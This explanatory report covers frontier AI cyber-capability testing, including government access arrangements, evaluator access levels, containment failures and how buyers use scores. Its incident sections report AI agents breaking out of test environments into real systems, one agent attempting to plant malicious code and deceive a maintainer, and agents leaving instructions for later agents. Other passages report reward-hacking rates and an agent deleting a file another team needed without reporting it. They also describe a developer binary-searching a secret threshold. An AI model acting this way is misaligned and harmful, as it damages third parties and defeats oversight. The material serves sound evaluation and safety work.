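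Partial checks are often better at exposing a bad tool than at proving a good one. If two laboratories can't reproduce a score, or if a model fails the test but regularly succeeds on real systems, the builder knows something is wrong without counting any attacks. If the tool passes these checks, the builder can make a claim such as "in autumn 2026, higher scores went with more confirmed flaws in 40 public code projects". That would help a developer decide whether a new model needs closer study, but it wouldn't justify telling an insurer that a score ten points higher means $10 million more damage a year.

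## Running the checks safely and approving the tool for release

Most of the checks described so far require access to an advanced model before its release, often with its safeguards turned off. Only the developer can grant that access, and in 2026 governments began to influence who received it and in what order.

### The American order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and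 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The agencies also had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

The order's 30 days of government access come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. If those partners then have the model for four weeks before the public does, government access could begin about 58 days before launch. Summaries of the order often get this slightly wrong. IBM, which reports that an earlier draft had 90 days, describes the period as the 30 days before release.

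Thirty days is probably enough to run an existing test, since even a long cyber range run takes only a few days and testers can do many runs at once. It is far too little time to build and validate a new range like Zero Energy, so the benchmark has to be ready before the model arrives.

The order also rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Developers can decline to take part, and the order does not stop them from releasing a model that scores badly.

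Little else about the framework is public. A White House official said the agencies had finished it by the 1 August deadline and had begun discussing next steps (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not released the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies either (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Outsiders can be fairly confident that the process exists, but they have no evidence about how good it is.

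CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. These auditors could catch problems that a 30-day government test would miss, but they will work for the companies they audit.

### The European arrangements

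The European Commission has much stronger legal powers than the American agencies under the order. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to require the developer to reduce systemic risks. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to use qualified independent evaluators and pass on their reports.

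However, the EU is short of people to do the testing, since most leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere. To help fill this gap, the Commission's AI Office engaged the consortium led by Capgemini. Its other members are the consulting firm Wavestone and the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE), France's national measurement and testing laboratory. ITPro reports that Capgemini will model emerging cyber risks, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out technical assessments on demand.

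ITPro says this work could lead to mandatory technical audits before developers deploy highly capable models in the EU, though this is only an expectation. A measurement laboratory is a sensible partner because such laboratories routinely check whether a second team gets the same result. Consulting firms may work for AI developers or their customers, so the AI Office should ask for a list of such clients before relying on an assessment.

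The Commission also plans a separate EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be operational in 2027. This capacity must cover cybersecurity, and it will test models' abilities and developers' measures to reduce risk. It won't be a conformity assessment body, so a good result will support a developer's case for compliance but won't certify it. The Commission has also promised criteria for who counts as a qualified evaluator.

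The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are preparing a third project that could easily be confused with these, a secure platform where hospitals, power companies and other organisations can try out AI for defence. They do not intend it for judging whether a model complies with the AI Act, so a good result there would be little evidence of whether the model could be misused.

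### AISI's interrupted access

AISI has no legal right to test models and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements worked well in April 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI had about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, while its American counterpart expected about $10 million for the year.

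The arrangement looked much less secure in September. AISI said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI the new models until American authorities had tested them (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so the policy may delay British tests without always preventing them.

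In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express points out that the announcement didn't name all of them, so it doesn't show whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which would have been difficult without OpenAI's cooperation. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long that will last.

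If governments or developers withhold the most capable models from assessment, the published scores will make progress look slower than it is. A tool should therefore report "not assessed" as a separate result, so that nobody mistakes a missing score for a low one.

### How much access a tester needs

Under the EU's code, outside evaluators are to get "sufficient access", but the code doesn't define the term. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report based on consultations with 39 experts. The table applies these levels to cyber tests.

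| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it adds to a cyber assessment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Final answers, refusals, basic documentation | A test of the product as customers receive it | The evaluator's account could be used to find jailbreaks or copy the model's behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as raw reasoning; fine-tuning; detailed documentation | Better elicitation, and evidence of cheating or of recognising a test | As above, with more information for anyone copying the model |
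| White-box | Weights, training data, full design records | A check on whether the model saw the test tasks in training | Theft of the model, or lasting changes to it |

Deeper access produces better evidence but exposes more to theft. Black-box access isn't necessarily safe either, since an attacker with a stolen password may be able to reach more sensitive systems. Careless sharing can do as much damage as theft. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

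Hurel and colleagues recommend established security principles, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. They divide the controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. For most cyber tests, the developer could keep the weights on its own machines and let the evaluator use a version with its classifiers off and its raw reasoning visible. This would give the evaluator most of the evidence it needs without giving it weights that could leak.

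If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can record every task the evaluator sends, which is a drawback when the tests are secret. An evaluator with classified tasks would need a copy of the model on its own secure computers, or a hosting arrangement that stops the developer from reading the tasks.

Google supported the RUSI project, and developers took part in its workshops. The report also leaves out government testers and open models, so its risk ratings don't automatically apply to the NSA or AISI. A tool's builder can still use the report's access levels to state the minimum access each type of result requires.

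### Secret or public tests

Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because secret tasks stay out of models' training data. Keeping cyber tasks secret also limits misuse, because a benchmark with working attacks on real software could serve as instructions for attackers.

A secret threshold also means a developer can't easily adjust a model to score just below it. But developers can ask the American government about models still in development, and every answer reveals something about where the threshold is. Suppose a developer can make 100 versions of a model, each slightly more capable than the last. It submits the middle version, uses the answer to rule out half the versions, and repeats with the rest. If the test gave consistent results, the developer would find the threshold in at most seven submissions, since 2⁷ (128) is more than 100. The agencies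 could prevent this by limiting the number of submissions.

The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't find the mistakes. A classified benchmark could have as many faulty tasks as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, and only people with a security clearance could notice them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism of the American process, in which the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether a company deserved early access. Lawmakers had already criticized the administration's wider AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

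The order does a little to address the first criticism. It requires the NSA director to consult other officials and allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but neither provision gives anyone outside government a right to inspect the benchmark.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

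This seems a practical way to find technical mistakes, and it wouldn't require publishing any tasks. If 16% of the tasks were faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, even a random sample of 30 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one faulty task, although the auditor would still have to recognise it. But the research centres are less independent of the government than of the developers. They already work with the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking, and may be reluctant to embarrass them.

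An evaluator can keep the tasks and solutions secret while publishing the kinds of attack they cover, the number of tasks, the settings, the grader's error rate and the auditor's findings. It can release old tasks once it has replaced them and the software makers have fixed the flaws involved. Outsiders could then check past scores, though not current ones.

### When the test itself is dangerous

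If the containment fails while a model's safeguards are off, a cyber evaluation can become a real attack. This happened several times in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems from an outside company's test environment. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until someone told them.

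AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in the same month. In ten of 122 runs of a cyber range with seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

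The overall rate was about 8% of runs, but it differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The ten runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An ordinary confidence interval for the rate would therefore be misleading.

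Anthropic's three cases amount to about one per 47,000 runs, a far lower rate than AISI's. The tests differed too much for this to show that Anthropic's models were safer. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outside people and systems alone.

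These actions began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. It said it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as the models improved.

Running more tests also makes an accident more likely. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an incident, the 299 runs needed to rule out a 1% success rate have about a 26% chance of causing at least one. Containment that is adequate for ten runs may therefore not be enough for the larger trials needed for reliable results.

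### What testers have changed

After the incident, AISI committed to several changes:

- network controls that limit what agents in its cyber ranges can reach
- a specific justification whenever an evaluation has internet access
- live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test
- limits on the possible damage, set on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its task
- extra checks that each task is correctly described and has a legitimate solution.

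It also began auditing past evaluations and planned an independent review with METR. On 1 October, AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Three weeks later it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

The later Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which is consistent with the new approach. The router error in that range endangered nobody outside it, but it shows that the builders of a test network can still miss mistakes.

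The American agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, testers should block all network connections except those on an approved list, and should attack their own controls before relying on them. They should plant markers that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't, and stop agents if the monitoring fails. Before restarting, they should confirm that the monitoring and shutdown systems work.

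The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent significantly exceeds its operator's limits without being instructed to. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI.) National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection don't count as uninstructed, because an attacker directed them. This matches the earlier distinction between hijacking and unrequested action. But a tester should log both, because either can damage a third party's server.

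### A procedure for releasing the tool

Once a tool passes its technical checks and its builder can run it safely, someone still has to decide whether other people should use it. The procedure below combines published recommendations with steps inferred from the failures described so far.

| Step | What has to happen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass criteria | The builder writes down what would count as failure before the final trial | Published: the International Network recommends preregistering evaluations |
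| Safe test conditions | The builder assesses the dangers and tests the containment | Published: the American agencies' October practices |
| Independent review | Outsiders inspect the tasks, grader and raw results | Published: the Federation of American Scientists proposes this for the American benchmark |
| Pilot with intended users | Users interpret sample results before the tool's release | Inferred from reports that gave conflicting impressions of the same test |
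| Statement of limits | The builder lists the attacks, defences and access levels that the tool doesn't cover | Published: the International Network advises evaluators to state what they leave out |
| Version numbers and records | Every result identifies the exact tasks, harness and grader | Published: Irregular dates its snapshots, and SC Media's commentary calls for a record of every evaluation |
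| Expiry date | The builder sets a date and a level of model ability beyond which the approval lapses | Inferred from saturated tests and AISI's outdated judgement about internet access |
| Withdrawal rule | The builder says in advance which faults would cancel a result and whom it would notify | Partly inferred: SC Media's commentary supports notification, but the list of faults comes from past failures |

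The person who approves the tool shouldn't be its builder, who will have spent months on it and may already have promised it to customers. The approver could limit approval to one use. For example, a tool that ranks models well but misses some hidden abilities might be good enough to pick models for closer study, but not to clear one for release.

The pilot should test whether people understand the results. The builder could give 20 intended users a sample report and ask them whether it covers the public version or the vetted one, what "not assessed" means, and whether a low score rules out hijacking. If more than two of them get any answer wrong, the builder should rewrite the report and test it on 20 new people. That cut-off is arbitrary, but the builder should set it in advance.

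Version numbers help only if the builder changes them whenever a repair could affect the score. The builder should then retest two or three earlier models on the new version. If their scores rise by ten points, readers will know that a similar rise for a new model may come from the repair.

A rough expiry date can be calculated. If the longest task in a test is k times the best model's current time horizon, and the horizon doubles every d months, models will reach the end of the test in about

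d × log₂(k) months.

AISI's longest puzzle took a person 12 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% horizon of about two hours, so k was 6. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the puzzles would have stayed useful for about another 12 months. But with 50 million tokens, the horizon was already about 14 hours, longer than any of the puzzles, so they could no longer measure improvement. The builder should therefore test with the largest token budget a realistic attacker could afford, and set the expiry date well before the calculated one. The approval should also lapse early if a model does much better than any in the tool's original trial.

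Withdrawal is harder to organise because one fault can affect many customers. Irregular found that a single problem in one evaluation scenario had caused the incidents its customers disclosed. A builder needs to know which runs used the faulty version, and SC Media's commentary argues that evaluators should be able to establish this months later. Grounds for cancelling a result should include leaked tasks, a grader that misses too many successes, and a second laboratory's failure to reproduce the scores.

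The builder should then retest every model that the faulty version helped to clear, starting with those closest to the danger threshold. A developer can restrict a closed model during retesting, but not an open-weight one, so tools used to clear open-weight models should meet stricter criteria from the start.

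## How purchasers are expected to use the results

A hospital or government department buying an AI product will usually rely on someone else's test results to decide whether the product is safe enough for the job, rather than build a cyber range to test it. So far, American and British officials have mostly offered buyers help with testing, contract terms and checklists. Some campaigners want governments to refuse contracts to developers whose models fail a review.

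### American and British guidance

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US federal government, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. When it launched the platform in August 2025, GSA described it as a place to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions".

CAISI agreed with GSA in March 2026 to help with the testing. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), it will help develop methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality in the work USAi's users do. The two agencies plan guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA adds that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that other agencies will get checklists to apply to their own missions. The announcements include no pass mark,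 certificate or list of approved models, so each agency would still have to judge a product against its own work, though with better methods than it could easily develop alone.

GSA can spare agencies a lot of repeated work, but it can't test in advance every combination of files, software and permissions that a team might give an agent. A busy agency might get a different impression from the way GSA promotes USAi. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* reports that GSA began charging for the platform in September 2026. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, said GSA handles acquisition and testing so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key".

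GSA has also written a contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when the government buys a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or a product in which one is an important feature, and government data will go into or come out of it. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may assess the model automatically for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. Agencies therefore have a right to test the model, but they might never exercise it. Cyber capability isn't one of the named factors, although "safety" could include it.

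Contractors also have to give notice of changes and incidents. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor may be responsible for meeting the requirements even when another company controls the model. Such a contractor needs its own agreement with the model's developer, or it may not hear about a change until customers notice it. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved to see the clause but still had practical concerns.

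The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) asks project teams to score their own risks. It covers procurement as well as design and operation. A team looks for risks in nine categories, including security, and rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

| Likelihood score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% |
| 2 | 5% to 20% |
| 3 | 20% to 50% |
| 4 | 50% to 80% |
| 5 | Above 80% |

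The risk score is the likelihood multiplied by the impact. The team compares it with the organisation's risk appetite (how much risk its board will accept), then decides whether to avoid, reduce or accept the risk, or transfer part of it to someone else.

Multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score, each from 1 to 5, is easy, but it handles rare disasters badly. A 1% chance of a catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a near-certain event with negligible impact. A 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both get a likelihood score of 1. A team buying a powerful agent should write down the estimated probability and loss next to the score.

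### Should federal contracts depend on a review?

In a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed using federal purchasing to enforce pre-release evaluations. To get federal contracts, a developer would have to complete an evaluation based on best practices from NIST and CAISI and receive "a greenlight for release". The evaluation would cover cyberattack and, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

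The group would apply the review to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. It prefers to set the threshold by developer rather than by model because a model's abilities also depend on its harness and computing power. CNA notes that California uses a similar threshold for its safety reporting requirements.

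The proposal's main attraction is speed. The group lists contract conditions among the measures that would make oversight "immediately enforceable", before Congress creates a permanent enforcement office. The condition would be milder than a licence, because a developer that refused the review could still sell to private customers. It would have little effect on a developer that didn't want federal work.

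Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary process. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a broader plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), under which a regulator would set binding safety standards that could never be lowered.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects to a purchasing condition in an OpenAI policy blueprint of the same name, arguing that the methods needed to decide soundly who gets a contract don't yet exist. A weak test can approve dangerous models and also wrongly deny contracts to other developers. Suppose that 100 developers each submit a model, and 10 of the models are too dangerous to release. A review catches eight of those 10 and wrongly fails nine of the other 90. Two dangerous models are approved, and nine of the 17 developers that fail lose their contracts by mistake.

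Staffing is another difficulty. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports mandatory vetting of all frontier models but describes CAISI's $15 million budget as too small for reliable and systematic assessments. The Indian Express reported an even lower budget of about $10 million. If CAISI had a backlog, a developer could lose a contract because CAISI reviewed its model late.

The review would also give officials a way to punish a company they were in dispute with. To guard against this, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that reviewers step aside when their agency is involved in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action with the developer. It also suggests that the government keep a public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details.

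Other critics oppose vetting altogether. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) says Trump scrapped an earlier requirement to share safety test results because he thought it would slow innovation and help China take the lead. Loesel wrote this four days before the letter, so he wasn't responding to the contract proposal. A contract condition would probably slow developers less than a general ban on unapproved releases, but any developer that depended on government sales would feel similar pressure to wait.

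The lack of a validated test is the most serious of these objections, because more money or better conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't fix it. The government could avoid much of the problem by requiring developers to complete a named evaluation and share the result with the buying agency. Agencies would then get the evidence without anyone having to treat it as a reliable yes-or-no answer.

### Tools that buyers can use

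Four recent tools are useful to buyers in different ways, though not all of their makers had buyers mainly in mind.

| Tool | What goes in | What the buyer gets | Main limitation for a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's tool, by Hodgson and colleagues | Answers about the buyer's AI system | Advice on which security controls to install | It gives advice about one system, not a ranking of products |
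| The US Energy Department's Mjölnir AI Testbed | An uploaded AI model | Measures of how vulnerable the model is to attack, and comparisons with other models | It covers models used in the energy sector |
| The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit | The team's estimates of likelihood and impact | Risk scores, a workbook and a dashboard | The scores are only as good as the estimates |
| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | Nothing from the buyer | Published test results for each model | The tests don't include the buyer's own systems |

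Hodgson and colleagues cover AI systems of any type, from design to operation, and don't intend their guide to replace legal advice or expert consultation. A buyer could answer the guide's questions for a product it is considering, then ask the vendor which recommended controls are already in place.

The testbed is closer to a product comparison. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities and technology vendors can upload a model and attack it in various ways. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails. Users can see which model is most robust and by how much. The department expects the results to inform decisions about where to use AI in energy systems. But a utility that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't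 have its weights, so it would probably need the developer's help to test the model this way.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, lists 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, but not every model has been through every test. It has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer can compare the two only on the tests they share. Models with similar names can also behave very differently. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on the reward-hacking test, compared with 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so a vendor's statement that its product "uses Gemini 4" isn't precise enough.

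The reward-hacking test is relevant to anyone buying an agent, because an agent could delete files a company needs even when no attacker is involved. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

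Buyers should also know how Gray Swan makes money. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises evaluations to the laboratories whose models appear in the tracker. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* identifies co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for reward hacking.

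None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured them. They may be better, or their developers may have learned from working with the company. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, so a partnership doesn't guarantee a good score. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop them entering training data, so outsiders can't easily check them. A buyer should look for a second source before paying much more for a model because of its place in the ranking.

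### Choosing between two coding agents

The procedure below combines the government guidance with what testers have learned about how to interpret scores. The example is a fictional electricity company, with invented figures, that wants a coding agent to maintain its billing software.

The company first writes down how it will use the agent, which will fix bugs overnight with nobody watching, about 20,000 tasks a year. The agent will need the source code and a test database. For this use, published results on whether the model leaves other people's files alone are much more relevant than results on its ability to find new browser flaws.

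Next, the company checks whether the tests covered the product being sold. It asks each vendor for the product's exact model version, safeguards, access level and harness, and compares them with those tested. A result for another version, or for the same model with its safeguards off, can still help the company decide what to investigate, but it shouldn't go into the calculation as a measurement of the product on sale.

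The company then separates the risk to society from the risk to itself. The risk that criminals will jailbreak the model into writing malware is important to society, but the company's purchase won't change that risk much, because the model is on the market anyway. The company's own losses depend more on whether the agent obeys hidden instructions or exceeds its task. The company may still refuse to buy from a developer with poor safeguards, but it should record that as a policy decision and not as an estimate of its losses.

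Agent A acts outside its instructions in one of every 1,000 tasks, and agent B in one of every 10,000. Over 20,000 tasks a year, a purchaser would expect this to happen 20 times with agent A and twice with agent B.

The company can't take these rates from Gray Swan's tracker, because the tracker's scenarios test for cheating and may offer more opportunities for it than ordinary billing work does. The best model there cheated in 0.8% of runs, which would mean 160 events a year. A pilot would be a better source. In 3,000 tasks, about eight weeks' work, agent A has only a 5% chance of causing no events, while agent B has a 74% chance. The pilot needs good logs, because an event nobody notices will be counted as good behaviour.

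The company now adds facts about its own setup: what the agent may change, what data it can reach, and who would notice a mistake. With broad permissions, the agent can change the live billing system and connect to the internet. Suppose 30% of events then do damage, at an average cost of $200,000. With limited permissions, the agent works on a separate copy with fake customer data, has no internet access, and needs a person's approval before changes to sensitive parts of the software go live. Suppose only 1% of events then do damage.

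| Permissions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 20 × 30% = 6 damaging events a year, or $1.2 million | 2 × 30% = 0.6, or $120,000 |
| Limited | 20 × 1% = 0.2, or $40,000 | 2 × 1% = 0.02, or $4,000 |

Choosing agent B over agent A cuts expected damage tenfold, while limiting permissions cuts it thirtyfold, so agent A with limited permissions does a third as much expected damage as agent B with broad ones. Doing both is safest, but agent B's advantage is worth less when permissions are limited. Agent B saves the company $1.08 million a year compared with agent A under broad permissions, but only $36,000 under limited ones. If the company limits permissions, it shouldn't pay more than $36,000 a year extra for agent B's better behaviour.

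The cost of approvals can change which option is cheaper. If one task in ten needs approval, and each approval takes five minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, the company pays about $10,000 a year. If every task needs approval, it pays $100,000. Agent A with limited permissions then costs $140,000 in damage and staff time, more than the $120,000 for agent B with broad permissions.

The 1% is also the least certain figure. If the limits are weaker than the electricity company thinks and more than 3% of events still do damage, the choice of agent matters more than the permissions. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, so the electricity company should have a red team try to break its limits before relying on them. The company also needs a separate estimate of the hijacking risk, since neither agent's event rate measures how easily an outsider can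 redirect it. Limited permissions would help against hijacking too, because a hijacked agent could reach less.

A company that uses the British scale has to word the risk carefully. If the risk is "the agent acts outside its instructions at least once this year", the probability is almost 100% for agent A and 86% for agent B, assuming events are independent, so both get a likelihood score of 5. The scores become useful if the risk is "the agent does damage at least once this year".

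| Permissions | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Over 99%, score 5 | 45%, score 3 |
| Limited | 18%, score 2 | 2%, score 1 |

### Contract terms and later changes

All these estimates assume that the product stays the same, so the company needs a contract that requires the vendor to tell it when the product changes. GSA's clause is a useful starting point. The company could ask for notice before the vendor changes the model, quick reports of security incidents, and the right to test the product and suspend its use. It should also agree with the vendor on how it will get its data back if it stops using the product.

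FedScoop reports that when the government ends a contract early because of the contractor's failure, GSA's clause limits the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the affected order. On a $1 million order, the contractor would pay at most $250,000 and the government would cover the rest. A private buyer could negotiate a different limit, but should do so before its staff come to depend on the agent.

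The UK government advises teams to keep reassessing risks because AI systems have no "final version" to validate against. The electricity company has as much reason to repeat the assessment when the system gets a new harness or permission as when it gets a new model, even if the vendor considers the change a minor update.

Suppose an update to agent B raises its rate of unrequested actions from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 1,000. At about 385 tasks a week, the agent still has a 68% chance of taking no unrequested actions in its first week. A week without one is therefore weak evidence that the rate has not risen. The company should run the new version with limited permissions first, and keep the old one available until it has more evidence.

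### Why a government test isn't a seal of approval

A vendor may truthfully advertise its model as "tested by CAISI" or "tested by AISI", but testing doesn't imply approval. A high score on a capability test can be a reason for concern. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, which shows that it can attack a network but doesn't show that it is safe to install on one. A company that sells attack testing might buy the model because it can attack networks.

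These governments don't claim to certify products through their tests. AISI doesn't assess particular deployments, the EU's planned evaluation capacity won't certify compliance, and the American order rules out using its classified benchmark for a mandatory licence. A contract condition like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would come closer to certification, but its "greenlight" would cover releasing a model to the public, not connecting it to a particular company's billing system.

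The product also contains many parts that the government may never have tested. Legal 500 describes services in which one company develops the model, another hosts it and a third builds it into an application. Even a perfect test of the model would miss a mistake by the third company that lets the application read every employee's email. The buyer can also introduce problems, such as by leaving an administrator's password in a file the agent can open. In the electricity company's case, the same model produces $4,000 or $120,000 of expected damage depending on its permissions, so the company could not tell from a certificate for the model alone which figure applies.

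A buyer can often learn more from a bad test result than from a good one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* says that a model that meets FAR.AI's minimum standard for resisting jailbreaks may still be insecure, but one that fails can be broken with publicly documented techniques. Similarly, a buyer could reasonably reject a product or demand a fix if the product's model obeys hidden instructions in most tests, but couldn't conclude from a good score that its own deployment was safe. The buyer still needs to check a bad result against the product, because the vendor may have added a protection that the test left out.

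### Do buyers act on the scores?

A brief search up to early December 2026 found no documented case of a buyer choosing, rejecting or restricting a product because of a frontier cyber risk score. Such cases may exist in private purchasing records. Gray Swan's tracker, only a few days old, was too new to have affected many contracts.

Accounts of how purchasers will use the results are mostly expectations. Kolter expects organisations that host open-weight models themselves to want this kind of information, and iAfrica reports that he also hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Both ideas are plausible, but he co-founded the company that publishes the scores. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model after the attack on its systems because of refusals by American models, so the switch isn't an example of a purchaser acting on a published rating.

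Congress's audit agency, GAO, recommended that GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically. All four agreed. If the agencies also record which test results officials saw and what the officials decided, researchers could start to study whether the results affected the decisions.

An experiment would give clearer evidence of whether risk scores change purchasing decisions. Researchers could show purchasing officials the same two bids, ask each official to choose one, then show half the officials the risk scores before everyone chooses again. If 30% of the officials who saw the scores changed their choice, compared with 10% of the others, the scores probably changed about 20% of decisions.

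The new decisions could still be worse. If the electricity company moved from agent A with limited permissions to agent B because B scored better, then became less cautious and gave B broad permissions, its expected damage would rise from $40,000 to $120,000 a year. Researchers should therefore record both which product officials would buy and how they would set it up.
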